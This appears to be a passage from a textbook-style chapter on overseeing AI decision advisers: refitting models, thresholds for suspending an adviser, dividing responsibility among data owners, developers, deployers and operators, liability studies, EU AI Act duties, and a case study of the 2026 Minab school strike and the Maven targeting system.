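Refitting improved calibration markedly, but its effect on ranking depended on how the model handled missing inputs. When submodels were used for missing inputs, the refitted model detected only three more cancers than the original. Calibration remained poorest for Black patients, so after a refit an analyst should check calibration within subgroups as well as on average.

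This model's predictions had not influenced the new records, but an adviser in service has no such clean data. If a hospital refits its model on months in which nurses treated every flagged patient, the model will learn to rate such patients as safe, which is the same mistake as recalibrating 30% to 15%. Holdout patients are the safest source of data for a refit. The refitted model is also a new version, so it should run silently beside the old one before replacing it.

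### When to suspend the adviser

A rule for suspending the adviser needs an error-rate threshold, a person with authority to act and a way to work without the adviser. The threshold should come from comparing decisions made with and without the adviser. Suppose control-room operators decide 8% of cases with incomplete data wrongly when they work alone, and catch 60% of the adviser's errors when they work with it. They miss the other 40%. Ignoring correct advice that they wrongly override, they make more wrong decisions with the adviser than without it once its error rate on those cases passes 0.08 / 0.4 = 20%.

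With 100 incomplete cases a month, the rule could be to suspend advice on them after a month with 20 or more errors. Chance still affects the result:

| True error rate | Chance that a month triggers suspension |
|---|---|
| 12%, as in testing | 1.5% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 24% | 85% |

A false suspension would happen about once in five or six years. If the error rate doubled to 24%, the rule would probably detect it in the first month, but by then about 24 wrong recommendations would have reached operators. Some events therefore justify suspension at once, such as serious harm to which the advice contributed, an unannounced version change, or a data feed fault that the input tests missed. If the fault affects only cases with a certain input missing, the organisation can suspend advice on those cases only.

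Regulators have so far said more about the need for monitoring than about when to suspend a system. CISA and ASD's ACSC name drift as a risk for industrial AI, which can occur when new data differ from the training data or when somebody changes the production process, and they call for monitoring and oversight. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI medical devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. For now, each organisation has to set its own limits for suspension. Before operators see a suspended system's advice again, a silent run on current data would show whether the repair has worked.

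## Assigning responsibility and investigating failures

A complete case record can show that the Eastmoor adviser used a stale reading and that the engineer followed its advice. Somebody still has to decide who should explain the overload, put it right and accept any penalty. Several people and organisations had some control over the decision, and each can answer only for the part they controlled.

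### Who can answer for what

| Party | What they control | What they might answer for at Eastmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner, who maintains a data source | The accuracy, age and labels of the data | A device that puts a new time stamp on old readings |
| Developer | The model, its input tests and its display | Software that doesn't notice a reading has stayed exactly the same for nine minutes |
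| Deploying organisation | Where to use the adviser, and the staffing, training and deadlines | Putting the adviser into service without testing it on lost telemetry |
| Operator | The decision in a single case | Ignoring a far-end reading that contradicts the advice |
| Overseer | The review of the adviser's record, and its suspension | Leaving the adviser in service after the log shows that it often fails when a substation goes silent |

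A hospital that trains a model on its own records is data owner, developer and deploying organisation at once. When different organisations hold these roles, each may assume that another checks for stale data. A contract can settle which of them pays for a mistake, but the operators may never have read it, so their training has to cover what the software does and doesn't check.

More than one party can be fully responsible for the same failure. The engineer would have seen that the reading was old if the device had kept the original time stamp or if the software had flagged the frozen value. Either would have prevented the overload, so the data owner can't excuse its fault by pointing to the developer's.

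### When to hold an operator responsible

According to Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) in *Don't blame me*, moral responsibility typically requires that a person's actions contributed to the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. For an operator, this comes down to four practical conditions:

- Information: the operator could see evidence that the advice was wrong, from a source that did not share the adviser's fault.
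- Time: the operator could examine that evidence before the last time to decide. The Eastmoor engineer had eight minutes, minus whatever other alarms took up.
- Authority: the operator could reject the advice without asking permission or facing a penalty for it.
- Training: the operator had learned how the adviser fails and had practised working without it.

If one of the conditions was missing, whoever could have provided it should answer for its absence. But an operator who skipped the training offered can't use ignorance as an excuse, and one who had no time to check should still have taken the cautious option if there was one.

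An investigator can test these conditions by asking what other competent operators did in the same position. In the invented simulator results, operators caught only three of 30 wrong recommendations based on an old reading with a new time stamp. An engineer disciplined for missing that fault would be punished for a mistake nine in ten colleagues would have made, and the next engineer would probably miss it too. When the old time stamp was visible, operators caught 60% of the errors, so it would be more reasonable to ask why an engineer missed one.

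### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Two of Elish's cases are Three Mile Island, where a valve's indicator light misled the operators, and Air France 447, where the pilots had to take over from the autopilot with unreliable airspeed readings. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that an account which stops there leaves out the designers and managers who made those mistakes likely.

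A later case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to address the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but brought no criminal charges against the company. The driver had failed at her job, but Bainbridge had warned decades earlier that people are bad at monitoring automated systems.

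The usual reply to Elish is that someone still has to make the decision and answer for it. Software can't explain itself to a victim's family or go to prison, and if nobody is named as responsible, everyone involved can blame somebody else. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at US Central Command, said of lethal strikes that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible," Military Times reported. She ruled out holding a machine or a software engineer responsible.

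Gibson's argument is about commanders, who can delay a strike or order another check. It is much weaker for a junior analyst with two minutes per case. An organisation creates a crumple zone if it names only the person who took the final action. The two positions are compatible if the organisation names a person responsible for each decision that shaped the outcome, including buying the adviser, setting the deadline and cutting the staff.

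### How restricted choices change the sense of responsibility

An adviser can make decisions safer by removing dangerous options, but the operator may then feel less responsible for the result. Faas and colleagues tested this with 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system disabled the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

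People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had less influence and knowledge. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions.

The one-action group also made the most accurate decisions. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy, so the restriction improved safety only when it left no real choice. Participants in every group could reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. An engineer whose control-room screen offers only "accept" and "reject", with no other workable plan, has similarly little real choice.

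Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice, but the study's design also allows a more worrying interpretation. Participants answered the questionnaire after a final situation in which every action led to a crash. Those with several options felt more responsible, even though none of the options could have prevented that crash. If their answers reflect how they felt about the final crash, an interface can make operators accept blame by offering choices that only look useful.

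Earlier mistakes may also explain part of the difference. In the first nine rounds the AI never disabled the correct action, so people in the one-action group could crash only by rejecting that action, while the others could also crash by choosing a wrong one. The participants were not drone experts, and nothing real was at stake. The paper's abstract reports that judgements of the AI system did not change between groups, but its results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Judgements of the developer did not differ significantly.

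### Blame for following or rejecting advice

An operator who expects blame for overriding an AI may follow its advice against their own judgement. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer studied such blame in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice.

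When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment did not similarly protect the doctor. The safest course for the doctor was to give standard treatment that the AI had also recommended, but this option is not available when the AI recommends something else.

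*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 1,300 adults about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality. In a case of bleeding in the brain, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleeding, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had detected the bleeding, telling participants how often its alerts were wrong reduced the blame on the radiologist.

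In the Copenhagen study, more than four in five of the model's cardiac arrest alerts were false. If a dispatcher ignores a true alert and the case goes to trial, a jury that hears only about that alert can't tell that the dispatcher was usually right to be cautious. Correct overrides rarely lead to a lawsuit, so nobody describes them in court unless the organisation has kept a record.

In these experiments, people read short descriptions, knew that harm had occurred and did not deliberate with other jurors. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions, so the effects may be larger or smaller in court. But operators can start practising defensively before any court reaches a verdict. An organisation can reduce this pressure by promising in writing not to punish an override made for a recorded reason, even if the advice turns out to be right.

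### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act's high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of electricity, and systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients.

| Article | Main duties | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12, on logging | The system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification |
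| 14, on human oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it | It sets no test of when oversight is effective |
| 26, on deployers | The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk | It sets no minimum time for a check and no limit on workload |

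Of the four conditions for holding an operator responsible, Article 26 covers training and authority, Article 14 covers part of the information, and neither mentions time. A deployer could argue that the "support" required by Article 26 includes enough staff, but a regulator or court would have to decide whether eight minutes is enough for a switching decision.

The data owner has no separate role in the Act. Deployers must ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If another company runs the Eastmoor telemetry, its duties come from a contract or from electricity law. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The database fault in Allegheny County lasted two and a half years, so a six-month archive would have covered only a fifth of it.

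These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Providers and deployers that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

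The Act provides for fines but does not say who owes damages to an injured person. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but has withdrawn it. A revised directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. This helps a patient if the AI adviser was defective, but not much if the adviser worked as designed and the hospital gave the nurse no time to check its advice.

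American medicine has no comparable list of duties set in advance. State courts decide after a patient is harmed whether the doctor gave the care a competent colleague would have given. This lets a court consider the deadline and the missing data in a particular case, but a hospital can't know beforehand how much checking will be enough. The standard also changes with practice, so once most doctors use an AI adviser, a doctor who ignores it may find that choice harder to defend.

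The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The law of war applies to those systems, and it requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. Feasibility depends on the time and information available, so the law of war does not set a number of minutes either.

### The Minab strike: what the evidence establishes

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Satellite images and video show much of what happened. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the Revolutionary Guard naval base beside the school, and found that a precision strike had damaged the school around the same time. The United States was the only country in the conflict using Tomahawks.

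The school building had once been part of the base. Images show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that the site gained three public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times. Anyone who checked the target against recent public information would have had strong reason to doubt that it was military.

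In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missile hit its target, and the mistake was in identifying the building.

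The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them. Four months after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings, as the Associated Press (2026) noted in a reconstruction of the attack.

The number of deaths is also unsettled. The differences partly reflect whether 168 is the total or only the number of children.

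| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports them | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iran's Press TV, in November 2026 | 168, including 123 children aged 7 to 12 |
| Iranian officials, as The New York Times reported in March | At least 175, most of them children |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children |

### The outdated record and the unread note

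The account of what went wrong inside the US military comes almost entirely from unnamed officials. They told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had supplied a target code that still labelled the building as military. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that code to create the coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check the agency's data against newer imagery when the data are old, and the preliminary inquiry had not established why nobody did.

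The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated that database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry.

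The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But an image from 2018 already shows the painted walls and play markings, so even the old picture may have shown a school. The age of the imagery would then matter less than whether anybody checked whether it showed a school. A letter on Senator Kaine's website complains that staff kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. If each revalidation only confirmed the previous label, it would have given the record a recent review date without adding any new evidence.

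CNN's sources describe a different failure. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed them. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that US officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

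If nobody who approved the strike could see the note or a warning, the main failure was in the data and the systems that carried them. If commanders saw that the record was out of date and went ahead, they met the knowledge condition and must answer for the decision. The UN mission came closer to the second view, finding that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly.

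The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the UN mission's finding that the United States relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The accounts of the Pentagon inquiry instead describe an outdated label. Both could be true, but an input test that rejects old records would address only the outdated label.

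### What the Maven system did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs for military planners and includes Claude, a language model from Anthropic. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. According to Bloomberg, staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old military label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

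Sources disagree about whether this made Maven a cause. Officials told The New York Times in March that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) relies on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the analysts responsible for the target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have exposed it. That argument supports using AI to check targets, but it doesn't show what Maven did.

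The officials in the Bloomberg investigation instead describe overreliance. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. If they took the absence of a warning as reassurance, they made an omission error. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

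Palantir's statement and the officials' account can both be correct, because software can meet its contract while its users believe that it does more. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often form their own ideas about what such tools do. The developer should answer for any misleading display or training, and the deploying organisation for letting staff rely on a check that did not exist. According to another unnamed source, Palantir added a function after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This shows that the check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised it earlier.

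Mistakes like the one at Minab have happened without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. AI may still have made such a mistake more likely by putting more targets through the process in less time.

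### The pace of targeting and the human review

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Checking whether an old record is still true does not speed up in the same way, because someone must obtain and examine current evidence.

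Checking 1,000 targets at 30 minutes each would take 500 staff hours, or just over two days for 20 analysts working 12-hour shifts. Checking only the records with a warning about their age would have been quicker. The staffing and time figures are invented, but planners could have done the same calculation with real ones before accepting the deadline.

People reviewed the targets in stages, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg's account, reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. As with several operators at the same screens, extra reviewers give little protection if they all rely on the same wrong record.

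Albergotti's sources say reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours and could have requested a computer comparison of old and new images if they noticed something odd. It is unclear whether anyone did, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the underlying intelligence. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

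A separate team might have asked different questions, because mapping the civilians near a target starts with the surrounding area and depends less on the label in the database. Central Command's group for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and officials told Bloomberg that no member of such a team reviewed the site. They blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. A review by such a team was not required, and it might not have found the school.

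### Investigating the strike

Central Command carried out the strike, ordered the investigation and, according to CNN, has held the report since April 2026. A general from outside the command led the inquiry, which gives it some independence. A US official told CNN that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to wait until after the US elections but had made no final decision.

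A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so the 30 days would not yet have started. A fixed date for an interim report would avoid this problem.

Secrecy also stops others from learning. CNN's sources say Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews, although the material could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. By early July, the military had not asked the DIA for its usual full review of the intelligence. One official said the internal investigation replaced this review, while a source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

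Civil aviation separates investigating failures from assigning responsibility. Under international rules, an accident investigation such as the BEA's aims to prevent further accidents, while courts and employers decide on blame. An organisation that uses an AI adviser could do the same by sending urgent safety findings to other operators within days and leaving discipline until later. Courts may also take up the Minab case. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) cites a November report by Iran's Press TV that Tehran had started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries. Both outlets are state-run, and the report does not name the courts.

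### Questions at each link

An investigator can trace a failure through the data, the AI's advice, the human check of that advice, and the decision. The questions below apply in hospitals, control rooms and military headquarters.

| Link | Questions | Evidence to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Who owned the record? When did somebody last compare it with the world, rather than approve it again? Who knew that it was wrong, and why did the correction not reach it? | The record's full change history, warnings attached to it, and notes in other systems |
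| Advice | Did the adviser find the case, rank it or only display it? Which inputs did it use? What did the contract, the manual and the training tell users about stale data? | The saved inputs and output, the software version and the training material |
| Check | What evidence did each reviewer consult that the adviser had not used? How long did they spend? Who decided to skip an optional check? | Access logs, time stamps, staffing lists and the reviewers' other cases that day |
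| Decision | Who approved the action, and what did they know? Could they have delayed or refused? Who set the deadline, and what would a delay have cost? | Orders, messages, approval records and early interviews |

The investigator should then replay the case, correcting one thing at a time. For Minab, the investigator would attach the 2019 note to the target record in one replay, give reviewers a current image in another, and allow two more days in a third. If a correction would probably have stopped the strike, whoever could have made that correction bears some responsibility.
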